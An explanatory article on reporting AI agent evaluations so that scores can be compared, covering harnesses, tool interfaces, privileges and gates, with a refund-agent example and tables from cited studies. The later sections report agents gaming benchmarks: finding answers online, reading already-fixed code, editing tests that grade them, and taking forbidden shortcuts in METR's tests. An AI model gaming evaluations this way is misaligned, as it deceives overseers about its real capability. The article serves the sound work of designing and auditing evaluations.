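# What to report about an AI agent evaluation so that its results can be compared

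## What an agent evaluation measures

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. In an agent evaluation, evaluators set the agent a task, let it act on files, a website or a database, and score what happened. Companies use these scores to choose between models and to judge whether a product is ready for release, and public leaderboards use them to rank models.

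Earlier tests of language models mostly consisted of a question and an answer to mark. An agent reaches its result through a series of actions, each of which depends on the available tools and the state left by the previous action. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, therefore count the task's wording, the tool interfaces and the starting state of the environment as part of the agent's input. A failure may then come from an ambiguous task or broken test software, even when nothing is wrong with the model.

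### An example: the refund agent

Suppose two research groups test an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. The example is loosely based on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and on a refund task in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The agent can write to the customer and has five tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `look_up_order(order)` | Returns the customer's name, the items, the price paid, the delivery date and any earlier refunds |
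| `update_order(order, status, note)` | Writes a status and a note into the customer database |
| `issue_refund(order, amount)` | Sends money back to the card that paid |
| `read_policy()` | Returns the text of the refund policy |
| `hand_over(order, reason)` | Passes the case to an employee |

The written policy has four rules:

1. Customers can have their money back within 30 days of delivery.
2. Refunds on an order never add up to more than the price paid.
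3. Any refund above $100 needs an employee's approval.
4. The database must contain a reason for every refund and every refusal.

These rules are sentences in a document, which the model may follow or misread. Separately, the test may or may not include something else that would stop a $300 payment.

Each group gives the agent the same 100 requests, of which 60 call for a refund, 25 for a refusal and 15 for an employee's decision. A second language model plays the customers. The success rate is 82% in Study A and 64% in Study B. Both groups use the same model, and with 100 attempts in each study, an 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so something else about the two tests must differ.

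### From task to score

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to stop. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a $64 lamp that arrived broken twelve days ago. The evaluators load the shop's database in a known state and pass her request to the harness, which is the software around the model (prompts, tool definitions, memory, retries and stopping rules). The harness combines the instructions, the list of tools and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model responds with a tool call, `look_up_order(4417)`. A tool call is only text, so nothing has happened in the shop yet. The harness parses the call and carries it out in the environment, which is the files, services, accounts and simulated users that the agent's actions affect. The database returns the order, and the harness appends this observation to the text and calls the model again. In the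 same way, the agent reads the policy, refunds $64, writes a note in the database and sends the customer a reply. The run ends there because this harness stops when a reply contains no further tool call. A time limit or step limit could have ended it sooner.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, describe the loop with three procedures. Let sₜ stand for the whole state at step t, including the history, the files, the environment and the remaining budget. A harness h then repeats

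cₜ = Cₕ(sₜ),  aₜ ~ πₘ(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ Uₕ(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

until the third procedure, Tₕ, signals the stop. Cₕ builds the context cₜ. The model m draws a response aₜ from its distribution πₘ. Uₕ carries that response out on task x, collects the observation oₜ and updates the state. The model enters only the middle expression, and it receives cₜ, the part of the state that the harness selects.

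*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) also distinguishes the model's proposal from the action that the harness executes, since one proposal can lead to several actions or to none. If the refund agent proposes to pay out $300 and a check stops the payment, the proposal is evidence about the model, but the unchanged bank balance also reflects the check.

The scorer is the rule, program, model or person that turns a run into a result. In the refund studies, it is a program that compares the final database and payment ledger with the state that correct handling would have produced. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method. Such a program ignores what the agent says it did. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the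 reservation exists in the database. A scorer can also fail a run that served the customer well. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a booking task in the successor to τ-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though Anthropic judged that its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

Since an agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, the rule for combining runs also matters. If an agent has a 75% chance of success per run, the chance of at least one success in three independent runs (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The chance of success in all three (pass^3) is 0.75³, about 42%. Metric names are also an unreliable guide. Zhu and colleagues found three benchmarks that use "Task Completion Metrics", "score" and "ACC" for essentially the same check.

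### Why the score belongs to the whole system

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of agents that change things outside the conversation, write the object under test as a configured system:

S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model and H is the harness. E is the environment, including the state it exposes, the actions it allows and their consequences. U is the user or institution that delegates the task. It supplies the objective and the authority to pursue it, and may remain available to answer questions or approve steps. (This U is unrelated to the procedure Uₕ.) In the refund studies, U is the shop. The customer bears the consequences but delegates nothing, and Zhu and Cai distinguish such people from U. She belongs to E because a language model plays her.

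The formula omits the task and the scorer, so a score depends on S, the set of tasks, and the scorer, including its rule for repeated runs. The configuration is everything in that list that could change while the model and the task stay the same.

Zhu and Cai argue that a benchmark score cannot be attributed to the model's weights alone if a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model accomplishes. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how large such changes can be by running 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

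| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude minus GPT, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 of 63 | 31 of 63 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 of 63 | 34 of 63 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 of 63 | 33 of 63 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 of 63 | 38 of 63 | −30.2 |
| Each vendor's own (Claude Code, Codex) | 31 of 63 | 35 of 63 | −6.3 |

Each task counts once in these figures, so chance affects them. Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, less than one standard error if the two results are treated as independent samples. That is too small to conclude that Claude is the better model even there. The gap between the models shifts by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, roughly three standard errors, so the shift is much less likely to be due to chance. One possible reason for it, based on the run records, is that PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, so the agent keeps waiting when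 a command hangs. This happened in 34 runs under PI, on two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most of its commands, so it loses little.

Estimates of how much the harness affects scores vary considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another under a common harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when switched to Claude Code, though this is only one model and one favourable switch. Wang and colleagues ran every combination of five models and five harnesses three times on 107 medical tasks, and attributed about a quarter of the variation in scores to the harness and its interaction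 with the model. In Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding comparison summarised in *Doc2Harness* (2026), the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. On the office tasks of *OfficePrism* (2026), the same model with the same tool package differed by a median of 8.6 points between the best and worst of five harnesses.

These results can all be right, because the share of variance in scores due to the model or the harness depends on which models and harnesses were tested. Wang and colleagues tested models with 26 to 120 billion parameters, and a panel of near-equal models would tend to give the harness a larger share. Readers therefore have no standard correction they could subtract from a score to recover the model's part.

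The environment an agent runs in also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that infrastructure settings alone can change scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench followed its method when they reset the time, processor and memory allowances for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. Evaluations that use live websites can also change as the sites do. BrowseComp has agents search the open web, and when other researchers rebuilt it on a fixed copy of web pages, they found that a substantial part of the original tasks had become unsolvable because sites had vanished or gone out of date.

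### Which model, or which system?

Someone who asks whether Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra is better may want to know which model does better under equal conditions. This is a model comparison, and M should be the only part of S that changes. A buyer choosing between two products may instead want to know which complete system does better as supplied. This is a system comparison, in which M and H change together, often with parts of E as well. The last row of the table is a system comparison. Its gap of 6.3 points is useful to a buyer with similar tasks, but we can't tell from that row alone how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the harnesses.

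For a model comparison, Zhu and Cai ask evaluators at minimum to hold the harness fixed. Zhu and colleagues go further and want one shared framework for prompts, memory, tools and environment, since a difference in any of these could otherwise explain a gap between models. But a fixed harness may suit one model better than another. If Li and colleagues had used only PI, they would have reported that Claude lost by 30 points, a result that is accurate for PI but misleading for the other harnesses. Zhang and colleagues accept a single fixed harness if the evaluators disclose it and limit the ranking to that harness. Their alternative is a grid that varies model and harness independently, which shows how the two interact but requires many more runs.

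Evaluators cannot always test models under equal conditions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and harness, and notes that some harnesses set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator cannot see or correct. A system comparison avoids this problem, but it does not show each model's best performance. For example, Claude Code solved five fewer tasks than OpenHands when both used the same Claude model.

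### Four conditions and one kind of claim

A score is interpretable only together with the runtime configuration behind it, as the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) concludes. A full configuration, though, contains more settings than most readers will check. Four parts of it need a statement of their own, because the names of the model and the harness settle none of them:

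- The action surface is the set of operations the agent can request, with their arguments and the form in which results come back.
- The privilege model is the authority with which requested operations take effect: identities, credentials, read and write scope, network reach and duration.
- The gating policy states which actions meet a gate (a check outside the model that can allow, deny, change or hold a requested action before it takes effect), who or what decides, and what follows each decision.
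- The trace schema defines which events and fields the trace, the ordered record of a run, contains and what each of them means.

The fifth item, outcome linkage, is a claim by the evaluators that connects a condition or step of a run to its result, such as "The agent failed because it skipped the policy." The claim may rest on an association or on a demonstrated causal effect. Studies A and B could have the same five tool names and still differ on all four conditions, and any one of those differences might account for part of the 18 points.

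Writers use different terms for the same part of an evaluation, and sometimes the same term for different parts. The action surface is also called the action space, affordances or tools. The privilege model is often called permissions, but some products also use that word for gates. An account that lacks the right to pay is a limit on privileges, whereas a prompt that asks an employee before a payment is a gate. Gates are also called guardrails, approval gates or an approval mode. "Guardrail" can also mean a sentence in the model's prompt, which is not a gate because it leaves the decision to the model. A trace may be called a log, a transcript or a trajectory; a run may be called a trial or an episode; and a scorer may be called a grader, a verifier or an oracle. "Scaffold" means the harness, but the "evaluation harness" in Anthropic's guide is the separate software that administers the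 tests and collects the scores. In Epoch AI's phrase "model-agent combinations", "agent" means Claude Code or Codex without the model.

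## Action surface: what the agent can do

A list of tool names covers only part of the action surface, which also includes each operation's arguments and the form of its results. In the refund example, the schema for `issue_refund(order, amount)`, the machine-readable definition of the call and its parameters, might accept any positive amount, which lets the agent request a $300 refund. If the schema caps the amount at $100, a $300 request is invalid and the agent has to use `hand_over`.

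What a tool returns matters because the model uses that text to choose its next action. Suppose Study B used an older version of `look_up_order` that leaves out earlier refunds. Its agent could not tell when a new refund would push the total above the price paid, however well it understood the rule. If six of the 100 requests depend on an earlier refund, the missing field could explain up to six points of the 18-point difference between the studies.

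Counting an agent's tools doesn't show much about what it can do if one of them is a shell, the program that runs typed commands, because a shell accepts any command or script. *HyperTool* (2026) describes a more limited way to combine operations, in which one tool batches several calls, computes on their results and returns only the relevant part. The intermediate steps then stay out of the agent's main trace.

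An agent may also delegate to other agents. Even without `issue_refund`, the refund agent could cause a payment if it could instruct a second agent that had it, so the second agent's operations belong in the description too.

### Where the action surface ends

The action surface is distinct from the harness as a whole, but the two are easy to confuse because the model receives its tool descriptions through the harness. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the procedure that builds the context selects these descriptions, and the procedure that carries out actions routes the calls. The harness also controls how much history to keep, when to retry and when to stop, none of which changes which operations exist.

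In *HEPTABENCH*, a framework for testing agents on particle-physics calculations, Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) treat the harness and the added scientific tools as separate settings. They also point out that each harness has its own basic operations for files and code. Two agents with the same added tools can therefore have different action surfaces.

A setting is part of the action surface if it changes which calls are valid or what their results look like, and part of the agent's privileges if it changes only what those calls affect. For example, `write_file(path, text)` may write to a scratch folder that the evaluators delete after the run, or to a shop's live configuration. The model receives the same schema and confirmation in both cases, but the credentials and write scope differ.

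### Tools that read, propose and execute

A list of twenty tools may allow an agent to change a production network or only to look at it. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a review of agents that run networks and IT systems, separate tools by what they do to the system. They describe an agent at autonomy level k by a contract:

Cₖ = (Tₖ, Rₖ, Gₖ, Uₖ, Bₖ)

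Tₖ is the set of permitted tools. Rₖ is the evidence the agent must collect before it draws a conclusion or acts, and Gₖ is the set of gates it cannot bypass. Uₖ covers gradual rollout, rollback and audit, and Bₖ sets budgets for tool cost, delay, uncertainty and risk. (The letters are unrelated to the harness procedures Cₕ, Uₕ and Tₕ.) The tools then divide into three sets:

Tₖ = Tₖ(read) ∪ Tₖ(propose) ∪ Tₖ(execute)

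Read tools retrieve or query evidence. Propose tools produce reports, hypotheses, plans or draft configuration changes. Execute tools apply changes to an operational system. Bilal and colleagues consider an agent to have moved from advice to operational autonomy once it has at least one execute tool, meaning that Tₖ(execute) is not empty.

In the refund example, `look_up_order` and `read_policy` read, while `issue_refund` and `update_order` execute. `hand_over` is closest to a proposal, since an employee makes the decision. The agent can also write to the customer without using any of the five tools. A message that promises a $300 refund may commit the shop to paying it, so a report should list replying to the customer as an operation with consequences.

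Separating tools that read, propose and execute prevents a common misreading of safety results. If an agent caused no harmful change in 100 runs, the result is informative only if the agent had execute tools. A tool's schema does not always show which category it belongs to. A shell can do all three. `write_file` drafts a proposal when it writes to a scratch folder but executes a change when it writes to a live system, so evaluators need to know its privileges to classify it.

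Bilal and colleagues offer the contract as a template for design and reporting but have not fully validated it at every level. Of the 13 operational systems in their review, eight only read information. The other five proposed changes or executed them within limits, but no evaluation covered the full chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

### How the interface changes results

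Comparing whole harnesses cannot isolate the effect of the action surface. Zhang and colleagues cite gaps of nearly 48 points for a single model under different harnesses, but memory, retries and prompts could explain part of those gaps. Experiments that change only the interface provide better evidence.

The best-known early example is SWE-agent, a system for repairing software. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands available to a model and the way the computer's state comes back to it. They argued that the Linux shell suits human programmers better than language models, and added a small set of commands on top of it. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. A search returned at most 50 results and otherwise asked for a narrower query. An editing command replaced a range of lines, displayed the new version and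 rejected edits with syntax errors. (That last check is strictly a gate.)

They then changed one part at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
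| No editing command | 10.3% |
| Linux shell only | 11.0% |

SWE-agent still allowed common shell commands, so the new interface mostly made existing actions easier to request and their results easier to read. The seven-point gap between the full interface and the shell is about 2.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. An added search tool that showed matches one at a time seemed to hurt performance. Agents tended to go through every match and exhaust their budget, and they solved 11 fewer tasks than with no search commands, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

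The paper's introduction gives SWE-agent an advantage of 10.7 points over the shell agent. This figure matches a comparison in which only SWE-agent's prompt included a worked demonstration. The advantage is 7.0 points when both prompts include one and 9.0 points when neither does.

Newer models need much less help of this kind. SWE-bench now has a leaderboard on which every model gets just a shell and a simple loop, to make models easier to compare. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.00% on the SWE-bench Verified subset with that minimal harness. Such a model clearly doesn't need the special commands of 2024 on these tasks. But a score so close to the maximum leaves little room for any interface to improve it, so it doesn't show whether interfaces still matter on harder work.

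Presenting the same capabilities in a different way can change an agent's behaviour. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared a command line with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to agents. It held the executable capabilities fixed and found that their presentation could substantially change both the agent's behaviour and the cost of the interaction. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reversed the order of the fields in an observation, which leaves the best action unchanged but can alter which action a model picks if it was trained on the original order.

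### One evidence store behind four surfaces

In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) studied whether an agent's success depended on an answer it found during the test. They used questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires agents to combine facts from Wikipedia passages. They gave agents four search actions that differed only in name and result format. All four searched the same store of passages with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, so the same query returned the same five passages whichever action the agent used.

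Each question had three versions of the store. CLEAN contained only the passages that the benchmark allows. GOLD included a sentence stating the correct answer, and SHAM included the same sentence with a wrong answer instead. Luo and Peng ran Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 135 questions, with at most eight steps per run. Each model had 540 results in each condition.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus SHAM, in points |
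|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 |

SHAM lowered the scores, so the agents' success depended on the value they were given, not merely on having a source of this kind. GOLD still beat SHAM when the necessary information was split between two passages, by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model.

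The agents had the same available actions in CLEAN and GOLD, but the gap between models changed. Qwen2.5-32B led Qwen2.5-14B by 5.0 points in CLEAN and trailed it by 0.6 points in GOLD, though a 0.6-point difference is too small to show that the order reversed. A report should therefore identify each reading operation and the data behind it, including the data's version or date.

Luo and Peng also break down the gain from CLEAN to GOLD by surface.

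| Surface | Action | Form of the result | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | `Search` | Documents | +17.8 | +15.6 | +6.7 |
| Tool | `Lookup` | Structured records | +14.8 | +18.5 | +11.1 |
| Memory | `ReadMemory` | Memory entries | +20.7 | +20.7 | +17.0 |
| Subagent | `AskSubagent` | Lines of a report | +18.5 | +12.6 | +10.4 |

Memory shows the largest gain for all three models. This only hints that name and format make a difference on their own, because the experiment held the surface fixed within each comparison and the figures by surface have no confidence intervals. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap between memory and retrieval is 14 questions out of 135.

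The subagent surface also shows that a tool's name can be misleading. `AskSubagent` searched the same store and formatted the passages as a report, without consulting another agent. Someone who saw only the tool list would wrongly conclude that the agent could delegate.

The wording of a result can also affect the score. In a smaller test with 38 questions, the store returned the correct answer in a different form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street", while the scorer still checked for the original form. In this test, Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.5 points lower with GOLD than with CLEAN.

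### Computer-use agents

The differences can be especially large for agents that operate software through its graphical interface. Such an agent may get a screenshot and click on coordinates, or it may get the accessibility tree, a structured description of buttons and fields originally meant for screen readers. *ComponentBench* (2026) compared these options within one harness. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of the tests with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with screenshots.

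Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.4% with pixels. It leads GPT-5 mini by 36.5 points when both work from pixels, but by only 2.3 points when GPT-5 mini has the accessibility tree. If a report named only the models and the shared harness, readers could not tell which comparison they were looking at. The experiment changed observations and actions together, so it does not show which mattered more.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) argues that the same model can look competent under one harness and helpless under another because the action and observation spaces differ. The paper's own data do not test this claim. Its authors ran no agents, but audited 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 23 of those verdicts were wrong, 16 because the scorer had rejected a valid solution and seven because the task was broken.

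Dong and colleagues attributed only six of the 122 genuine failures to invalid tool arguments or a limit of the action space. A different interface might still have prevented some of the others, because they classified each failure by the earliest decisive mistake under the interface the agent had and could not observe what would have happened under another. In 36 failures the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. SWE-agent, by contrast, gave the model an explicit message when a command had run without producing output. We don't know whether a similar message would have helped the computer-use agents.

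### Hard cases

Results from an agent with a shell aren't comparable with results from an agent with twenty specialised tools, even though the shell can often do everything the tools can if the agent writes the necessary code. Menzo and colleagues tested four combinations of model and harness on a long physics calculation, first with basic file and code tools and then with specialised physics tools added. At their chosen threshold, 3 of 20 runs passed with the basic tools and 20 of 20 with the physics tools. On simpler symbolic calculations, adding the same kind of tools raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 6 to 63 complete solutions in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 solved all 80 with basic tools alone.

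These gains don't come from the interface alone. The physics tools contain tested code that the agent would otherwise have to write, and some runs with added tools also had extra instructions. In preliminary tests, GPT models in Codex didn't call the physics tools until a prompt told them that the tools were available and preferable.

An agent with both options may also ignore the one the evaluators want to test. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with the command line in seven harnesses on one software task. Only 6 of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively. Prompting did not change this, but removing the alternative did. The harness made a larger difference than the interface. Costs varied across harnesses by a factor of 5 to 28 even when no MCP tools were attached.

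Comparing runs by the interface the agent chose is a weak substitute for an experiment. *CUAWright* (2026) did this for GPT-5.6 Sol on 105 desktop tasks. The agent fully completed 10 of the 30 tasks it handled through the terminal alone, and 19 of the 75 for which it also used the graphical interface. The paper calls the first group significantly better, but the difference in completion rates is less than one standard error. The two groups also contained different kinds of tasks, since the second included games and drag puzzles.

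A report should include the full schemas of any typed tools. If the agent had a shell, the report should list the system image, the installed programs with their versions, and how much output the model received. If the agent had both, the report should include how often the agent used each.

If a tool is available to the model but always fails, the report should list it and note that it fails. The model sees the tool and may spend steps on it, so leaving it off the list would misdescribe the run. Without the note, readers might think the agent had an ability it lacked. Dong and colleagues found a case of this problem in AssistantBench, a benchmark of tasks on the open web. Of the 23 audited failures, 5 were broken tasks in which search engines no longer worked or a CAPTCHA blocked the agent.

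A tool that is useless for the task may still influence the agent. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) suggests that such tools can help a model rule out irrelevant approaches. The report should therefore keep failing tools on the list, mark them as failing and give the error messages the agent received. Testing each tool once before the runs would reveal many of these failures. If a call fails because a credential is missing, the report should list the cause under privileges.

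**Tools that the agent discovers during the run.** An agent may search a catalogue for tools, install them, or write its own. The terminal-only runs in *CUAWright* included package installation and browser automation, so the starting list of tools did not cover everything the agent could do by the end. The report should give the starting list and state that it is open, meaning that the agent can add to it. It should also identify the catalogue or package source, with its date or version, and record the tools the agent added in each run.

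**A browser can bypass limits on other tools.** If the refund agent has a browser and can log in to the shop's administration page, it can make a payment there without calling `issue_refund`, so any limits in that tool's schema have no effect. Whether the agent can reach the page and log in depends on its network access and credentials, but the tool list must still include the browser as an operation with a very wide range.

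Disabling an agent's web tools does not necessarily stop it from looking up solutions. Menzo and colleagues disabled Claude Code's web search and page retrieval for this reason, but a shell with network access could fetch the same pages. Dong and colleagues therefore ask benchmarks to declare a retrieval boundary: a list of permitted sites in a closed test, or dated tasks and a log of sources when the agent uses the live web.

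### What to state

A tool list is closed if the agent cannot add to it and can act only through listed operations whose range of effects the report describes. A list with an unrestricted shell or browser is open in practice, even if nobody adds a tool during the run.

The list also needs a version, because small changes can make old calls invalid. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) renamed 13 household operations in a simulated environment, for example from `Go` to `NavigateTo`. A call in the old form then produced only a format error, although the operation still existed. A version number is useful only if readers can look up what it refers to. SWE-bench links its leaderboard versions to tags in a public code repository, and warns that a new number does not always mean a relevant change.

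For Study A, the statement could be this short:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tool list | Refund tools, version 1.3: five tools plus messages to the customer. No shell, browser or subagent |
| Schemas | Published with version 1.3. `issue_refund` accepts any positive amount |
| Observation format | Structured records, never shortened. `look_up_order` includes earlier refunds |
| Closed list | Yes. The agent cannot add tools during a run |
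| Test calls before the runs | All five tools worked |

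## Privilege model: with what authority the agent acts

Two refund agents with identical tools and schemas can send the same call, `issue_refund(4417, 300)`, and get different results because they use different accounts. One account can pay out any amount, while the other can only view payments. This difference is part of the privilege model.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, defines authority as permissions to act, such as to read, write, execute, communicate or transact. It can also include the right to make binding commitments for the organisation. According to the guide, organisations can increasingly describe what an agent is capable of but often lack a consistent way to decide what it may do in a particular workflow. An evaluation report has a similar gap if it mentions only that the agent "had access" to a payment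 system. A full description has seven parts:

- **Identity:** whose account the operation runs under. The refund agent may have its own account or use an employee's, which may carry rights that have nothing to do with refunds.
- **Credentials:** the passwords, keys and tokens that prove this identity, including any that the agent can find in a file it can read.
- **Read and write scope:** which records the agent can see and which it can change, with any limit on amounts.
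- **Network reach:** which computers and websites the agent's operations can contact.
- **Duration:** when the authority begins and ends. A token that expires halfway through a long run causes failures that have nothing to do with the model.
- **Inheritance:** how much of this authority a subagent receives.
- **Effects:** whether the agent's actions are simulated, resettable or live.

If effects are simulated, `issue_refund` returns a confirmation but no money moves. If effects are resettable, the agent changes a test database that the evaluators restore before the next run; if they forget, a correct refund in the second run looks like a double payment. If effects are live, a mistake costs a shop real money, so evaluators have good reason to narrow the agent's other privileges. If they do, the result applies to a more restricted agent than the one in the simulated test.

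### Least privilege and how agents get their authority

Least privilege is the long-standing computer security principle that a program should have only the authority its task requires. For the $64 lamp, the refund agent needs to read one order, pay up to $64 to one card and write one note. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains why least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. An agent chooses its tools as it works, so nobody knows in advance which records or subagents a task will require. Operators are therefore tempted to grant broad authority at the start.

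One common way to give an agent authority is a static role. An administrator assigns the agent's account a role such as "refund clerk", whose permissions stay fixed until someone changes them. The agent has the same authority in every run, whichever customer is writing. Its credential is often a fixed key, and the payment service cannot distinguish the intended agent from anyone else who holds that key.

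With a delegated token, a user authorises the agent to act on their behalf, usually within stated scopes and for a limited time. OAuth, a widely used standard, works this way. But the scopes are often coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `email.send` does not limit who receives the email or what it is for. Similarly, an employee's token for sending refunds could cover every order in the shop.

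A per-task grant is narrower still, because the system issues authority only when a particular action needs it, for example to pay up to $64 on order 4417 within the next five minutes. If the agent then confuses two order numbers, the payment fails, whereas under a static role the same mistake would go through and cause a loss. Per-task grants are difficult to build because services have no widely adopted vocabulary for describing a task's purpose. They also overlap with gates, since something has to decide whether to issue each grant. The report can list the resulting authority under privileges and the decision rule under the gating policy.

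Authority should narrow as it passes to subagents. A subagent that only summarises a customer's messages does not need the right to make payments. Surapani and colleagues warn that, in practice, a subagent may call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user whose request started the task. The World Economic Forum treats an agent and its subagents as one system for authorisation. That is a sensible rule for reporting what the whole system could do, but a report should also state what authority each subagent inherited. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a subagent avoided a harmful action or lacked the authority to take it.

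Broad authority can also make the agent what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a stranger's order. The customer has no right to that money, but the agent's account can refund any order. A test in which the account can refund only the customer's own orders cannot show whether the agent would issue that refund.

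### What the agent can do and what it may do

Rules in a prompt do not change an agent's privileges. A refund policy may forbid payments above $100 without an employee's approval, but the agent can still make them if its account has no limit. The policy may also require a refund that the account's limit blocks. A report should therefore state both the technical limits and the task rules, and explain how the scorer treats a result that the agent reached by breaking a rule.

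The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found this problem in its own evaluations. It had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed. This access also let them reach newer versions of the software they were repairing, in which other programmers had already fixed the fault. CAISI found the problem by searching its old transcripts with an AI-based tool and having people confirm the successful cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes the findings.

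| Benchmark | Tasks | How agents got credit | Share of logs, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the tests without a general repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | 15 | Produced the required effect without using the vulnerability under test | 4.8% |

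Internet access explains only the Cybench row and the first SWE-bench row. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the tool found three such successes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for o3, an older OpenAI model. On SWE-bench Verified, it found two for o3 and none for the other models. Since o3 attempted each of the 498 tasks once, the two cases account for 0.4 percentage points of its score.

That is too little to matter for most comparisons, though CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases. CAISI collected the logs for other purposes, and the models and number of attempts varied by benchmark, so the counts don't rank models fairly. Still, only two models succeeded by searching for Cybench solutions, and both were among the more capable ones. An open network connection could therefore favour stronger models, and the effect could grow as models improve.

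Attempts to manipulate the score were much more common than successes. Some agents edited the tests that would later check their work, but SWE-bench Verified restores those files before scoring, so the changes had no effect on the score. A report that mentioned only the agents' write access to the tests would make the evaluation seem easier to manipulate than it was.

CAISI calls it "cheating" when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it, even if the model breaks no stated rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench instructions never told agents not to look up solutions. The CVE-Bench instructions, by contrast, banned looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download and inspect the affected software. An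 agent that ignored the ban therefore had an advantage over one that took it literally and gave up a legitimate method, so the score partly measured how each model treated an ambiguous rule.

CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. In its security evaluations, agents can install packages and visit sites on an approved list. Even without network access, an agent can find answers in files it is allowed to read. CAISI once left a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could open, and the history of a software repository may contain later fixes. CAISI therefore also recommends removing files that contain answers, stating all the rules that evaluators intend to enforce and no others, and checking that agents followed them.

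Too many restrictions can also distort a result. A programmer at work can read documentation online, so an offline test may underestimate what an agent would achieve in the same job. The right setting depends on the task, and CAISI wants benchmark developers to specify which affordances, such as internet access, the agent should have and which rules its prompt should contain. SWE-bench Verified did not specify these clearly, and CAISI had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they had run it without internet access.

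### When forbidden shortcuts decide the result

The share of affected runs was small in CAISI's review, but it can be large enough to determine the result. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model took forbidden shortcuts more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In some runs it exploited faults in the test environment, and in others it obtained information that the task was meant to withhold.

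METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same data.

| Treatment of runs with forbidden shortcuts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

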